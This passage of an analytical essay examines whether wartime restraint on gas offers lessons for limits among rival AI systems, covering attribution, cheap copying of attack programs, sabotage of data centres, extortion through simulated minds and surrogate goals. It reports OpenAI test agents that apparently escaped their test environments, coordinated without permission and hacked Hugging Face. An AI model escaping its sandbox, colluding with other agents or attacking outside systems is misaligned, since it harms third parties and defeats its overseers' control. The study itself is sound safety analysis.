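Even a clear limit can fail if too many parties have to keep it. If each party independently has a 2 per cent chance of breaking it in a given year, the chance of a year without a breach is about 96 per cent for two parties (0.98²) and about 36 per cent for fifty (0.98⁵⁰). Over six years, roughly the length of the war in Europe, the chance falls to 78 per cent for two parties and about 0.2 per cent for fifty. For fifty parties to do as well as two, each one's yearly chance of a breach would have to be about one in 1,200, roughly a twenty-fifth of the original 2 per cent.

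If the same crisis tended to tempt all fifty parties at once, they would still commit one breach a year on average, but the breaches would cluster and more years would pass without any. The 2 per cent has to include accidental breaches as well as deliberate ones and, for automated systems, reprisals triggered by false alarms.

The number of parties also affects trust. In Goldstein's game, a side holds back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If there are many rivals and a single attacker is enough to cause total war, each party must think it more likely than not that all the others will hold back. With ten parties, each must think every other party is about 93 per cent likely to hold back, and with fifty, 98.6 per cent. A party may therefore trust each of its rivals individually and still decide to prepare for total war.

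The war in Europe had many belligerents, but in practice they formed two blocs, and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed on a common policy for gas. AI rivals could form blocs too. Fewer parties would then decide whether to break the limit, but just as many systems could break it by mistake.

A breach need not end the limit for everyone. The Geneva Protocol bound its parties only "as between themselves", and Japan used gas in China for years while gas was not used in the fighting in Europe. If fifty parties treat a limit as a separate understanding between each pair, they have 1,225 understandings, and a breach destroys one. This arrangement is much sturdier, but nobody comes to the victim's aid, as nobody replied with gas on behalf of Ethiopia or China, so the weakest parties get no protection.

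### Who pays for punishing a breach against someone else

A victim that retaliates protects itself against the next attack. A bystander that retaliates on the victim's behalf bears the whole burden but shares the benefit with everybody who relies on the limit. Fifty parties include 48 bystanders, besides the culprit and the victim. Suppose an unpunished breach weakens the limit enough that each bystander loses 2, or 96 in total. If punishing the culprit means losing 6, the group would be much better off if somebody did it, but no single bystander will lose 6 to avoid losing 2.

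If each bystander instead loses 10 when a breach goes unpunished, a lone bystander would act. When there are several, each can hope that another will. If they all reason alike, the stable outcome is that each acts with the probability that leaves the others indifferent between acting and waiting, so the chance that nobody else acts is 6/10. With two bystanders, each acts with probability 0.4, and at least one acts 64 per cent of the time. With forty-eight, each acts about 1 per cent of the time, and the chance that anyone acts falls to 41 per cent, so the culprit is less likely to be punished when there are more bystanders.

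The punisher also has to expect retaliation. In 1955 the physicist Leo Szilard, the source of Goldstein's idea of a matched list, proposed that the United States publish a "price list" for its allies. If the Soviet Union invaded a country on the list, the United States would destroy one Soviet city of appropriate size. Szilard acknowledged that the Soviets would probably destroy an American city in return, and accepted that loss as part of the plan. According to Isegoria's extracts from Schelling, the willingness to lose a city was supposed to prove American resolve. Churchill likewise exposed British cities to Germany's next reply when he promised Stalin that he would answer a German gas attack on Soviet troops.

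The oldest remedy is for everyone to expect the others to join in punishing a violator. Schelling mentions the old gang leader who can restore order to the underworld because each member obeys in the belief that the others will help punish whoever doesn't. This belief sustains itself once it exists, but so does the belief that nobody will punish. Rival AI systems could try to create the first belief by treating any party that fails to punish as a second offender. But then one breach, or one mistaken accusation, would oblige all fifty parties to fight.

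Sharing the burden of punishment is safer. Goldstein imagines AI systems that pool revenue to pay for a police force, and others that impose sanctions on members who break the rules. If 48 bystanders share a loss of 6 units from punishing a culprit, each loses an eighth of a unit, which is worthwhile even when the stake is only 2. Bystanders could also choose punishments that do them little harm, such as refusing to trade with the culprit. But a police force strong enough to punish any member can also attack any member, so rivals would have to trust whoever commands it. Trade sanctions avoid that problem but do less to deter a party that expects to win outright.

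### Finding the culprit

Bystanders have a further reason to stay out because they may not know whom to punish. Attribution, or finding out who carried out an attack, is easy when only two parties could have done it. Among fifty parties, a victim has 49 suspects. Suppose the attack leaves a clue that always fits the culprit and has a one-in-twenty chance of fitting each innocent party. On average, it will also fit two or three innocent parties. A victim that retaliates at random against one of the parties the clue fits will hit the culprit about three times in eight. The other five times, it will start a conflict with an innocent party.

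In the earlier example of the reprisal inequality, an attack stopped being worthwhile once a, the chance that the victim traces it to the attacker, passed about 0.35. Here a is three in eight, or 0.375, so the attacker is only barely deterred. A second, independent clue of the same quality would raise a to about 0.94, so good evidence can make up for a large number of parties. But the calculation assumes that nobody plants clues, and a third party that would profit from a war between two others has a strong reason to plant them.

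The best-documented attack by AI agents began on 11 July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken in. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and had notified law enforcement, but it did not know which model was behind the attack.

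OpenAI also did not know that its agents were responsible. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the first internal security alert that led to the discovery to 19 July, and the link to Hugging Face to 20 July. On 21 July, ten days after the attack began and five days after Hugging Face disclosed it, OpenAI (2026) announced that a combination of its own models had carried it out. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI found out it was the attacker when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

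METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, later reviewed the incident. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that they counted about 1,200 agents that had been communicating with one another without permission, about 700 of which took part in the attack.

Hugging Face used AI agents to read the log and did in hours what it said would usually take days, so AI can speed up investigations as well as attacks. The log showed what the attackers had done but not who they were. Hugging Face learned that from their owner, OpenAI, which had no quarrel with it and was willing to confess. A hostile government in the same position would have said nothing, and the disclosure of 16 July gives no sign that Hugging Face was about to identify the attackers on its own.

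Even an owner willing to report a breach may not know that its own systems have broken the limit. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Outsiders who want to check also depend on the owner. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR has since argued that AI companies should log such incidents systematically and that independent researchers should ideally investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Companies under one legal system could adopt this proposal, but enemies would have to let each other's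 investigators examine the machines they most want to hide.

The case also leaves it unclear who counts as the attack's author. No person at OpenAI ordered the attack, and about 500 of the agents in contact with the rest did not join it. A victim seeking reprisal could have targeted the agents, which OpenAI was already shutting down, or the company, which had not intended the attack. Britain faced a similar choice after the stray raid on London in August 1940 and bombed Berlin. Hugging Face could call the police because both companies are subject to courts that neither controls, but two rival states, or two AI systems acting on their own goals, have no such authority to turn to.

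Ten days is not too long for deterrence if the victim keeps a reserve that a first strike can't reach. A system built to retaliate within seconds would have had no known target, or would have had to guess at one. Some uncertainty can even help a victim avoid retaliating. In 1944 the British chiefs of staff could still refuse to accept the evidence of Japanese gas attacks, which they couldn't have done if the evidence had been perfect.

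Reprisal depends on knowing who attacked, and on balance this is harder between AI rivals than it was in the Second World War. A victim can tell who fired a missile at a data centre, and may be able to identify an attacker when there are only two rivals and no capable third party nearby. In network attacks among many parties, the victim by default can't identify the attacker, because its best source of evidence is the culprit. The systems' owners could solve part of this problem by keeping logs they can't alter and agreeing in advance on who may read them. Until they do, an attacker that stays silent has a good chance of escaping the reprisal that the limit depends on.

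## What changes when agents and weapons can be copied at little cost?

In 1939, even an attacker who didn't fear being identified would have had trouble getting enough poison gas. Britain, Germany and the United States all began the war short of it and needed years to build up their stocks. A rival AI system with one working attack program can make a thousand copies almost immediately, and it can copy itself as well. Copying therefore affects two of the wartime conditions, the difficulty of preparing an attack and the ability to reply in kind.

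### What a gas war required

In 1940, when Britain feared a German invasion, General John Dill, the head of the army, proposed spraying the invading troops with mustard gas, which would have been first use. The Director of Home Defence objected that Britain would lose the moral advantage of its pledge for "a minor tactical surprise", and that retaliation would be very serious on a crowded island. Dill withdrew the proposal, but Churchill supported it, and the Royal Air Force managed to assemble some bombers with spray tanks. According to CounterPunch's *Churchill's Poison Gas Stockpile* (2013), they had only 450 tons of mustard gas to spray, enough for one or two days of attacks. Meselson estimates that five tons are needed per square kilometre against unprotected troops, so the stock would have covered about 90 square kilometres once, in good weather. The International Churchill Society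 (2022) quotes Churchill as writing that those responsible for the delay in building up the stock "should be beaten up".

The United States was no better prepared. From the early 1920s, according to Burt and colleagues, none of its armed services had adequate defences against gas or much ability to retaliate with it. In January 1942 the Secretary of State wanted to offer Japan an exchange of pledges to observe the Geneva Protocol, but the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, refused. He thought only readiness to retaliate would deter Japan, and since the country wasn't ready, he preferred to "keep our mouths shut tight". That June Roosevelt publicly threatened Japan with retaliation "in full measure" if it went on using gas in China. He apparently did not consult the War Department, which could not have carried out the threat.

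The official history of the American build-up, *The Chemical Warfare Service* by Brophy, Miles and Cochrane (1988), shows how much work it took to prepare for gas war. Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland ran its mustard gas plant for two weeks in 1937 and did not start large-scale production until 1940. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Edgewood was still the army's only source of toxic agents. By the end of the war the army had made about 87,000 tons of mustard gas, 20,000 tons of lewisite, another blister agent, and over 20,000 tons of phosgene, which attacks the lungs. It had nearly five million artillery and mortar shells for the mustard gas, over 1.1 million bombs, and about 113,000 spray tanks for aircraft.

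All this required three new arsenals. The one near Denver covered about 20,000 acres and needed about ten miles of pipe to bring in drinking water. Between July 1940 and the end of 1945, the government spent about $316 million building facilities for the Chemical Warfare Service, though many of them made incendiary bombs, smoke or gas masks. Making gas also took steel and machine tools that were needed for other weapons. In 1941 the board that ranked military orders put chemical warfare items in the ninth of its ten priority grades, and Edgewood had to shut down much of its gas mask factory for a time. Finished gas also deteriorated. Crude mustard gas corroded its containers and gave off vapour that threatened to burst them.

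Germany began building a nerve agent factory in Silesia in January 1940, and it was not fully working until early 1942. Weekly (1988), in *Proliferation of Chemical Warfare*, writes that the plant could make 3,000 tons a month and that all sides together had over half a million tons of chemical weapons ready by 1945. He took most of his production figures from a popular history, so they are approximate.

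These shortages made first use less attractive. Britain might have held a beach with two days' supply of gas, but the enemy would then have had every reason to produce gas as fast as it could. By the time either side had enough for a long campaign, the other had enough to reply. But shortages also weakened the threat of reprisal, because Britain could have replied only briefly if Germany had been ready for a gas war in 1940. Costly preparation restrains rivals only while all of them are unprepared, or if they build up at about the same speed.

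An expensive weapon can also be kept secret. The Silesian factory took two years to build, and the Allies did not learn in that time what it made.

### Attack programs

Software costs almost nothing to copy, though finding a flaw in a rival's systems and writing a program to exploit it may take skilled people or capable agents a long time. The program's owner needs no arsenal or filling plant, and an inspector searching the premises would find a file that looked much like any other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think that a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most companies' AI projects.

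In the reprisal inequality, the gain from first use, G, rises when preparation takes fewer resources. Suppose that in the earlier example, where G was 10, the attacker had a gross gain of 22 and used resources worth 12 on preparation. If preparation no longer takes any resources, G rises to 22. The expected loss from a reprisal is still about 27.4, so the attacker still has reason to hold back, but by a much smaller margin. For the threat of reprisal to be strong enough, the victim now needs about a 76 per cent chance of identifying the attacker, up from 35 per cent, which is hard to achieve when attacks come over a network.

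Easy copying also removes the period in which neither side is ready. Britain and Germany had years to get used to fighting without gas before either could have used it on a large scale. Rival AI systems could have their full stock of attack programs on the first day of a conflict, before either had any evidence that the other would hold back.

Copying doesn't remove every limit on an attack program, though. The program works only while the flaw it exploits remains open, and its owner may not know when the rival is about to repair it. This creates pressure to use the program soon, which hardly existed with gas. Using the program may also reveal the flaw, so it may work only once against an alert enemy, however many copies its owner has.

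The victim of a software attack may get a copy of the weapon, because a program that enters a network can leave its code behind. Soldiers exposed to mustard gas got no supply of it to use in return. If the attacker's own machines have the flaw the code exploits, the victim can reply in kind within days without having prepared anything. A careful attacker will have fixed its own machines first, so the threat of such a reply protects the victim mainly against hasty attackers.

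### Data centres as targets

Stored copies of an AI agent do nothing until they have chips and electricity, so hardware limits how many agents can fight at once. The largest models also need great numbers of chips for training, the long computation that sets their weights. Chips and power supplies are much more like gas factories than attack programs are. They cost a lot, take years to build, and are hard to hide from satellites when gathered in one place.

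Hendrycks and colleagues propose a theory of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They expect no great power to let a rival build a superintelligence, meaning an AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. If the rival controlled it, the other powers would be at the rival's mercy, and if the rival lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. States would therefore sabotage any such project they saw coming, and a state that expected sabotage would have less reason to start one.

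A state could take increasingly severe measures against a rival's AI project. It might start by spying, then secretly degrade a training run or steal the model's weights. Next would come open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants, followed by physical strikes on data centres and, in the worst case, threats against targets unrelated to AI. No current defence can protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, cost several hundred billion dollars, and be open to sabotage during construction.

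A threat to sabotage a dangerous project is easier to believe than the threat to reply with gas, because sabotage removes the danger and the saboteur would want to do it anyway. In the terms of the first section, the threat combines punishment with denial, because the owner suffers a loss and the project fails.

A limit on AI research is also less stable than the limit on gas. The limit on gas forbade an act of war, and a state could keep it by doing nothing. Here the forbidden act is research inside a state's own borders, and enforcing the limit means attacking first. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews the published criticisms, using the case of a Chinese response to an American project. The most important objection for the comparison with gas is that nobody can say where the line is. A country can add chips and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that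 no single step seems worth a war. Schelling described the same problem with a limit that allows ten bombs and forbids eleven. Delaney notes the reply that uncertainty can also deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is still more careful than it would be if no NATO country ever did so.

Other critics doubt that sabotage would work or that anyone would attempt it. Developers might spread training over many sites or move it underground, although chips are still concentrated enough that this would take time and money. China might see no need to attack if it expects to catch up by stealing American weights. It might also fear retaliation for a missile strike on American soil.

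Delaney roughly estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it did, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its attacks would delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these give deterrence about a 25 per cent chance of working. The result depends heavily on his guesses, rising to 39 per cent if each is ten points higher and falling to 15 per cent if each is ten points lower. On his figures, deterrence is possible but not the default that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

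Keeping the threat effective could require governments to leave themselves open to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend understandings not to fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty limiting US and Soviet missile defences, and building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Delaney adds that a government that favours this kind of deterrence might forgo the highest level of computer security so that rivals can see what it is doing. But if those data centres also house the agents that would carry out a reprisal, leaving them exposed invites a first strike. A government that wanted both kinds of deterrence would have to keep its training centres vulnerable and its means of reprisal elsewhere.

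Sabotage also works much better before training ends than afterwards. Until then, destroying the data centre destroys the project. Once the model exists, its owner can store copies of the weights on disks anywhere. Destroying the data centre then removes the machines the model runs on but leaves the copies, so the saboteur gains only a delay and makes an enemy of a state that still has the model.

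### What stored copies do to a reprisal

Stored copies help a victim reply. In the earlier example, the victim's means of reply had a 0.9 chance (s) of surviving the first attack. If the victim keeps a second set elsewhere with an independent 0.9 chance of surviving, then s, now the chance that at least one set survives, rises to 0.99. A third such set raises it to 0.999. A victim of a gas attack would have needed a second stock of shells and more aircraft to gain the same protection.

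But the attacker can store copies too, which makes the reprisal hurt less. Suppose that 28 of the 40 units the attacker would lose are programs and data, and 12 are machines. With good copies it gets the 28 back, and L falls to 12. The expected loss from a reprisal, a × s × w × L, then depends on who has copies. (The chance a of tracing the attacker is still 0.95, and the chance w that the victim chooses to reply is still 0.8.)

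| | Attacker has no copies (L = 40) | Attacker has copies (L = 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Victim has no copies (s = 0.9) | 27.4 | 8.2 |
| Victim has copies (s close to 1) | 30.4 | 9.1 |

Copies can remove most of L, the attacker's loss from a reprisal. They increase s, the probability that the victim can reply, by at most a ninth because it was already high. When the attacker has copies, its loss from a reprisal is less than the gain of 10 from first use, so first use benefits the attacker even if the victim is certain to be able to reply.

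Let r be the share of the attacker's loss that its copies can't restore. If both sides store copies, s rises to 1 and L falls to rL, so the attacker's expected loss changes from a × s × w × L to a × 1 × w × rL. The new loss is larger only if r is greater than the old s. With s at 0.9, copying weakens the threat once it restores more than a tenth of the loss. Restraint holds until the remaining loss, rL, drops below about 13.2, which happens when copies restore more than two-thirds of the loss.

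Copies can create restraint if the means of reply were fragile to begin with. Suppose a knockout blow leaves s at only 0.3. The expected loss is then 9.1, and the attacker strikes. If both sides store copies that restore half of what a reprisal destroys, s rises to about 1, L falls to 20, and the expected loss becomes 15.2, which is enough to deter the attacker.

Copies can also reduce what the attacker gains. If it hoped to win by destroying its rival's programs, and the rival can restore them the next day, most of the gain disappears. When copies reduce G and L in the same proportion, r cancels from the inequality and only the rise in s is left, so restraint becomes firmer. In the example, G would fall to 3, well below the expected loss of 9.1. But an attacker that steals secrets or money keeps them however many copies the victim has, so G remains 10 while the punishment shrinks. Stored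 copies therefore tend to protect a limit on destruction but weaken a limit on theft, which was already harder to police.

A victim whose enemy has good backups could aim its reprisal at chips, which backups can't restore. In the example, a reprisal that destroyed 14 units' worth of machines instead of 12 would be enough to deter. But if the first attack was on software, blowing up a data centre is not a reply in kind. The other side may see it as a new and worse kind of war, and a limit that depends on both sides recognising what a punishment is for will be harder to keep.

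The inequality also leaves out the risk of theft, which grows with each extra copy. If a copy has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, twenty copies held separately give a rival an 18 per cent chance of getting at least one. The rival can then study the agent, test how it responds to threats, and perhaps run it.

### Rivals that reason alike

Two enemies might build their agents from the same model, such as one whose weights anyone can download. Some theorists think this would give each agent a reason to hold back that is unrelated to fear of reprisal.

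The best-known version of the argument comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In *Scientific American* in 1983, he described a Prisoner's Dilemma he had put to twenty friends, each of whom made a single choice that counted against all nineteen others. He argued that if they all reasoned well they would reach the same answer, so either everyone would cooperate and get 57 dollars each or everyone would defect and get 19, which made cooperating plainly better. Fourteen defected and got 43 dollars each, while the six who cooperated got 15.

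Copies of one program given the same information think much more alike than friends do. In the game used earlier, two agents get 2 each for mutual restraint and 0 each if both strike, while a lone striker gets 3 and its victim −1. Let q be the chance that the rival makes the same choice as the agent. Holding back is then worth 2q − (1 − q), and striking is worth 3(1 − q), so holding back is better if q is above two-thirds. If an unanswered strike left the victim with −18 instead of −1, q would have to exceed about 0.91.

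Causal decision theorists reject this calculation. They hold that an agent should choose based on what its choice would cause, and here neither agent's choice affects the other's. Suppose the rival copy has a fixed probability π of holding back, set by its code and information before the agent decides. Holding back is worth 2π − (1 − π), or 3π − 1, and striking is worth 3π, so striking is better by 1 whatever π is. On this view, the agent's restraint is evidence that its copy will hold back too but doesn't cause it to, just as a falling barometer is evidence of a storm but doesn't cause one. That evidence therefore gives the agent no reason to hold back.

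The usual answer is that two copies that reason causally get 0 each, while two that hold back get 2 each. The causal theorist can accept that and still say that the mistake, if there is one, lies with whoever built the agents. A designer who writes one program for both sides causes both choices, and should write one that holds back. Rival governments need to know whether the agents they face will hold back, which depends on how their makers trained them. They don't need to settle the old dispute over whether the programs themselves should reason causally.

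The practical objections seem more serious to me than the philosophical one, so to speak, because enemies would not leave their copies identical.

When rivals use copies of the same agent, each owner instructs and trains its own copy further, and each would gain by altering its copy just enough to strike while the other holds back. The relevant similarity is in how the copies make this particular decision, and two copies with the same weights but opposite instructions may make it quite differently.

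Enemies could try to measure how similar their agents are. In *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues studied agents that see only a single number for their similarity. They proved that this number allows the same cooperative outcomes as full access to each other's code, and they found that simple learning methods can reach cooperation. This is a much weaker requirement than CliqueBot's exact match. But somebody has to compute the number, and both sides have to believe it. An owner who could make a hostile agent score as similar could exploit a rival that trusts the score.

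### The same mistake on both sides

Copies of an AI agent share its flaws as well as its reasoning. Brophy and colleagues describe a wartime case of identical equipment that shared a flaw. American researchers examining captured German and Japanese gas masks found that the gas cyanogen chloride would pass through their filters in humid air. The U.S. Army expected enemy soldiers to tear off their masks and expose themselves to any other gas dropped in the same raid. It obtained about 25 million pounds of cyanogen chloride and put almost all of it into bombs, after improving the filter in its own masks.

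An attack program that exploits a flaw in one copy of an agent will usually work on all of them. The estimate that three stored sets raise s to 0.999 depends on each set surviving or failing independently. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the attacker has found a flaw common to all three, s can't be higher than 0.95, however many copies are added. A side could keep a reserve built on a different model, but it would have to pay for that model too. Repairs can also be copied as easily as faults. One corrected file can protect every copy within minutes, while Japan would have had to replace its soldiers' filters one by one.

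Copies can also agree on a false alarm. In the earlier example, there was one false alarm every ten days, and an independent second check reduced mistaken reprisals to about one in 27 years. If the second checker is a copy of the first and repeats half its errors, mistaken reprisals come every twenty days. The danger is greater if the two enemies use the same model, because a power failure that affects both could lead each to conclude that the other had attacked. Both might then strike within the same second, and each would take the other's strike as proof that it had been right.

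The cost of preparation no longer restrains an attacker that uses software, and nothing in the design of AI systems is likely to restore that restraint. It survives for hardware, which limits the size of a conflict and gives rivals something to watch and threaten, at least until a model has finished training. The ability to reply in kind is more secure than it was for gas if a side stores its means of reply in several places and does not rely on a single model. That helps most against a knockout blow. It might not deter theft, or an enemy whose copies would restore most of what a reprisal destroyed, even if the victim were certain it could reply.

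## What could rival AI systems threaten, and could it be simulated minds?

A reprisal deters only if the attacker would lose something it values. In 1940 Britain and Germany each had cities full of people their governments wanted to protect, and each knew where the other's cities were. It is much less clear what an AI system with good backups would mind losing. In the example used for the reprisal inequality, the attacker gains 10 from first use and has about a 0.68 chance of facing a reprisal, so it holds back only if it would lose more than about 14.6 in a reprisal. The condition of exposure therefore depends on whether AI rivals have anything worth that much to them that the other side can reach.

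### What an AI system has to lose

| What it could lose | Whether a reply in kind can reach it |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Yes, though a system that rents machines in many countries loses little at any one site. |
| Stored weights | Deleting them achieves little if copies survive. Stealing them does lasting harm, because the owner can't take the knowledge back. |
| Resources such as money and computing time | Yes, by theft, fraud or blocked access, if the rival can find them. |
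| Progress towards its goal | Only if the rival knows the goal and can obstruct it. |
| The people it acts for | Yes, as in 1940. A system acting on its own goals may have none. |

Almost any AI system that pursues goals has something to lose. Goldstein repeats a standard argument that an AI system will usually achieve more of whatever it wants if it has more power, autonomy and resources. Losing chips or money would therefore set back a system that designs medicines as well as one that wants to conquer a neighbour. But a system that needs only a few more days of computing to reach its goal, or that its developers are about to replace, would lose little from a reprisal a week later. Germany's leaders similarly had little left to lose in early 1945.

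An agent's progress towards its goal is the hardest thing to threaten. Suppose an agent sabotages a rival's shipping business, and the rival learns only that the saboteur spends its computing time on mathematics. Slowing down the saboteur's proofs might hurt it badly, but the saboteur would be unlikely to recognise this as retaliation for the lost ships. An agent also has a reason to keep its goal secret, since an enemy that knows what it values most knows what to threaten. But secrecy gives rivals more reason to strike first, because they can't tell what would restrain the agent.

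An AI agent acting for a state may not be exposed to the reprisals that the state would suffer. If a government tells an agent only to disable the enemy's radar, the agent has no reason to consider that the enemy will retaliate against one of the state's cities. The threat of reprisals restrains such an agent only if its instructions or training make it weigh reprisals against its own side, or if someone who does weigh them has to approve the attack.

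### Threats to create victims

Everything in the table exists before anyone threatens it. An AI system might also threaten to create simulated minds, meaning minds run as computations, and hurt them unless a rival does what it wants. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the mistreatment of minds inside a computer "mind crime" and mentioned blackmail as one reason an AI might commit it. Sentience Institute's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* lists threats among the somewhat plausible ways simulations could cause a catastrophe.

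This subject is part of the study of s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* cites Brian Tomasik's 2015 writing as an early example of work in the field. According to the guide, some researchers think the most likely foreseeable cause of an s-risk is an agent with very advanced technology that is willing to cause massive suffering to achieve its goals. This is a hypothesis about future systems, and nobody has shown that any existing program could be a victim.

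Britain could give its civilians gas masks and move children out of its cities, but a threatened AI system could not shelter simulated minds that do not exist yet and would run on its rival's machines. It could only destroy those machines or cut off their power, and the rival would probably regard either as an attack.

Computing power limits how many simulated minds an AI system could harm. Estimates of the computation needed to simulate a human brain differ by many powers of ten, but if one mind took 10¹⁵ operations a second, a data centre that performs 10²¹ could run a million minds at normal speed, or a thousand at a thousand times normal speed. The machines could do nothing else while they ran those minds, much as a bomber carrying gas had less room for explosives.

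The threat also works only on a rival that cares about the minds, whereas nearly everyone feared being gassed themselves. Suppose a threatener demands a concession worth 10 to it, and running the minds would use computing time worth 1. If the threatener is indifferent to their suffering, the threat is worth making once its chance of success is above one in eleven. If the threatener minds the suffering as much as its victim does, and counts it as a loss of 40, it loses 41 by carrying out the threat, so the chance of success has to be above 80 per cent. *Factors of extortion scenarios* makes the general point that extortionists may refrain from threats against values they share. The systems most willing to make this threat are therefore those indifferent to the minds' suffering.

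A victim of the threat to make simulated minds suffer can't answer it in kind. It would have to create suffering, which it hates, and the attacker wouldn't mind. The attacker's loss, L, in the reprisal inequality is then zero, so its expected loss from a reprisal is also zero, even if the victim is certain to reply. The victim could strike at the attacker's hardware instead, but like any reply of a different kind, that risks escalation.

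A threatener must also show that the minds exist. Air reconnaissance and spies could give some idea of an enemy's gas stocks, but any language model can write convincing pleas for help without a suffering mind behind them. The threatener could let its rival inspect the program on sealed hardware, as described earlier, but the rival could decline to look. And once the rival has refused a demand, the threatener gains nothing by running the minds in secret, because it can save the computing time and claim that it went ahead. This makes the threat weaker and the harm less likely, unless the threatener has set up a program to carry out the threat automatically.

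Schelling's condition that a threat needs an assurance, meaning that the threatener will hold back if its target complies, applies here too. But a rival that gave in would get little relief, because it couldn't confirm that the threatener had stopped running the simulated minds or wouldn't start them again the next week. An army that promised to stop using gas could at least show that it had stopped, because its enemy would see no more gas attacks.

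An attacker with enough computers to simulate a million minds could probably also shut down a power grid, and threatening to do that would influence almost any government. Threatening simulated minds would therefore be a poor choice against most targets. It becomes attractive against a system, or a group of people, that cares strongly about all minds and has little else the attacker could threaten.

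This gives developers an incentive to make agents immune to the threat by building them to be indifferent to simulated suffering, but indifferent agents are also the most willing to make the threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests a better defence, in which agents with overlapping values retaliate together against anyone who threatens what they all value. If most of the powerful agents cared about simulated minds, a threatener would have many enemies but also more agents to threaten, so concern without a willingness to punish could make things worse.

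### Could simulated minds suffer?

Functionalists say that a mind depends on how its parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the best-known argument for a view of this sort in 1995. In his thought experiment, a surgeon replaces a person's neurons one by one with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes, and at each stage they say that their headache hurts as much as before. If the pain were fading, a person who was reasoning well would be badly wrong about their own experience, which Chalmers thinks implausible.

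If functionalists are right, a threat to make simulated minds suffer could be real on ordinary computers. The threatener would still have to reproduce the workings of a mind, and printing cries of pain might be far from enough. Critics can reply that this assumes what is in dispute, because chips might not be able to do everything that living cells do.

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, applies to the physical system, not the program it runs. It measures how much a system's parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. People born without a cerebellum are conscious, even though it normally contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons. According to the theory, this is because the cerebellum's circuits work largely in parallel and hardly affect each other.

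Ordinary computer chips are also poorly integrated in this sense, whatever software they run. The theory implies that even a perfect simulation of a brain on them would feel almost nothing. An AI system threatening to harm simulated minds would therefore need special hardware whose parts interact as a brain's do, and building it would take time and money. That would bring back some of the slow, expensive preparation that restrained the use of gas. A common objection to the theory is that it also attributes consciousness to simple grids of components that do nothing intelligent.

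Others think consciousness depends on biology. The philosopher John Searle pointed out in 1980 that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't get anyone wet. Every creature known to feel pain has a living body, which pain helps to keep alive, whereas a program has no body to maintain. If this view is right, threats against software minds are empty, and a threatener would have to grow living nerve tissue to make them real. Functionalists answer that a simulated calculation is still a calculation, and that a mind is more like a calculation than a storm.

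A threat to make simulated minds suffer can work even though no experiment has settled whether software can suffer, because the target only has to think it possible. Suppose an agent sees a 1 per cent chance that software can suffer and a 10 per cent chance that the threatener is really running the minds it claims to run. If the agent multiplies these probabilities by the number of claimed victims, a million victims count as 1,000. A liar can just as easily claim a billion, which would count as a million. Weighing claims this way rewards exaggeration, so the agent would do better to trust claims less as the numbers grow, and to reject any number that the rival's known computers couldn't run.

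### Surrogate goals

Refusing to give in to any threat would protect an agent from this kind of extortion, but it would also make the agent impossible to deter. A surrogate goal is meant to avoid that problem. Tobias Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, gives the example of Alice, who wants money but cares more about staying alive. Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays. So Alice changes her values until she hates the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across as much as her own death. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses to pay and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and Alice stays alive.

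An agent that cares about simulated minds could learn to dislike some harmless computation as much as it dislikes harm to those minds, and a threatener could then threaten to run that computation instead. People can't easily change their values like this, but a developer might be able to train an AI system to have such a goal from the start.

The goal has to be unusual enough that it doesn't affect the agent's ordinary behaviour, which is why Baumann chose such an odd diameter for the sphere. He would prefer an aversion that grows with the sphere's size, because a threatener that wanted to make a stronger threat could then threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

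Baumann also argues that the change should leave threats as attractive as before. If the agent became easier to extort, it would lose more resources. If it became harder to extort, threateners might punish it for adopting the goal by targeting what it originally valued.

A surrogate goal would preserve deterrence, but only if the agent decides whether to attack. An attacker that hates the surrogate harm as much as the real one still expects to lose 40 in the reprisal inequality, so it still holds back. But if a government can override its agent, it can order a first strike knowing that the reprisal will produce only a sphere. Its enemy would foresee this and threaten the government's cities instead.

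### A worked example

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. It is safe if this holds however the parties would have behaved, so nobody has to predict who would have won. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, illustrate the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each country leaves the decision to a commission, which either sends the army to claim the desert or yields. In each pair below, the first number is the payoff of the country choosing the row.

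| | Other country sends its army | Other country yields |
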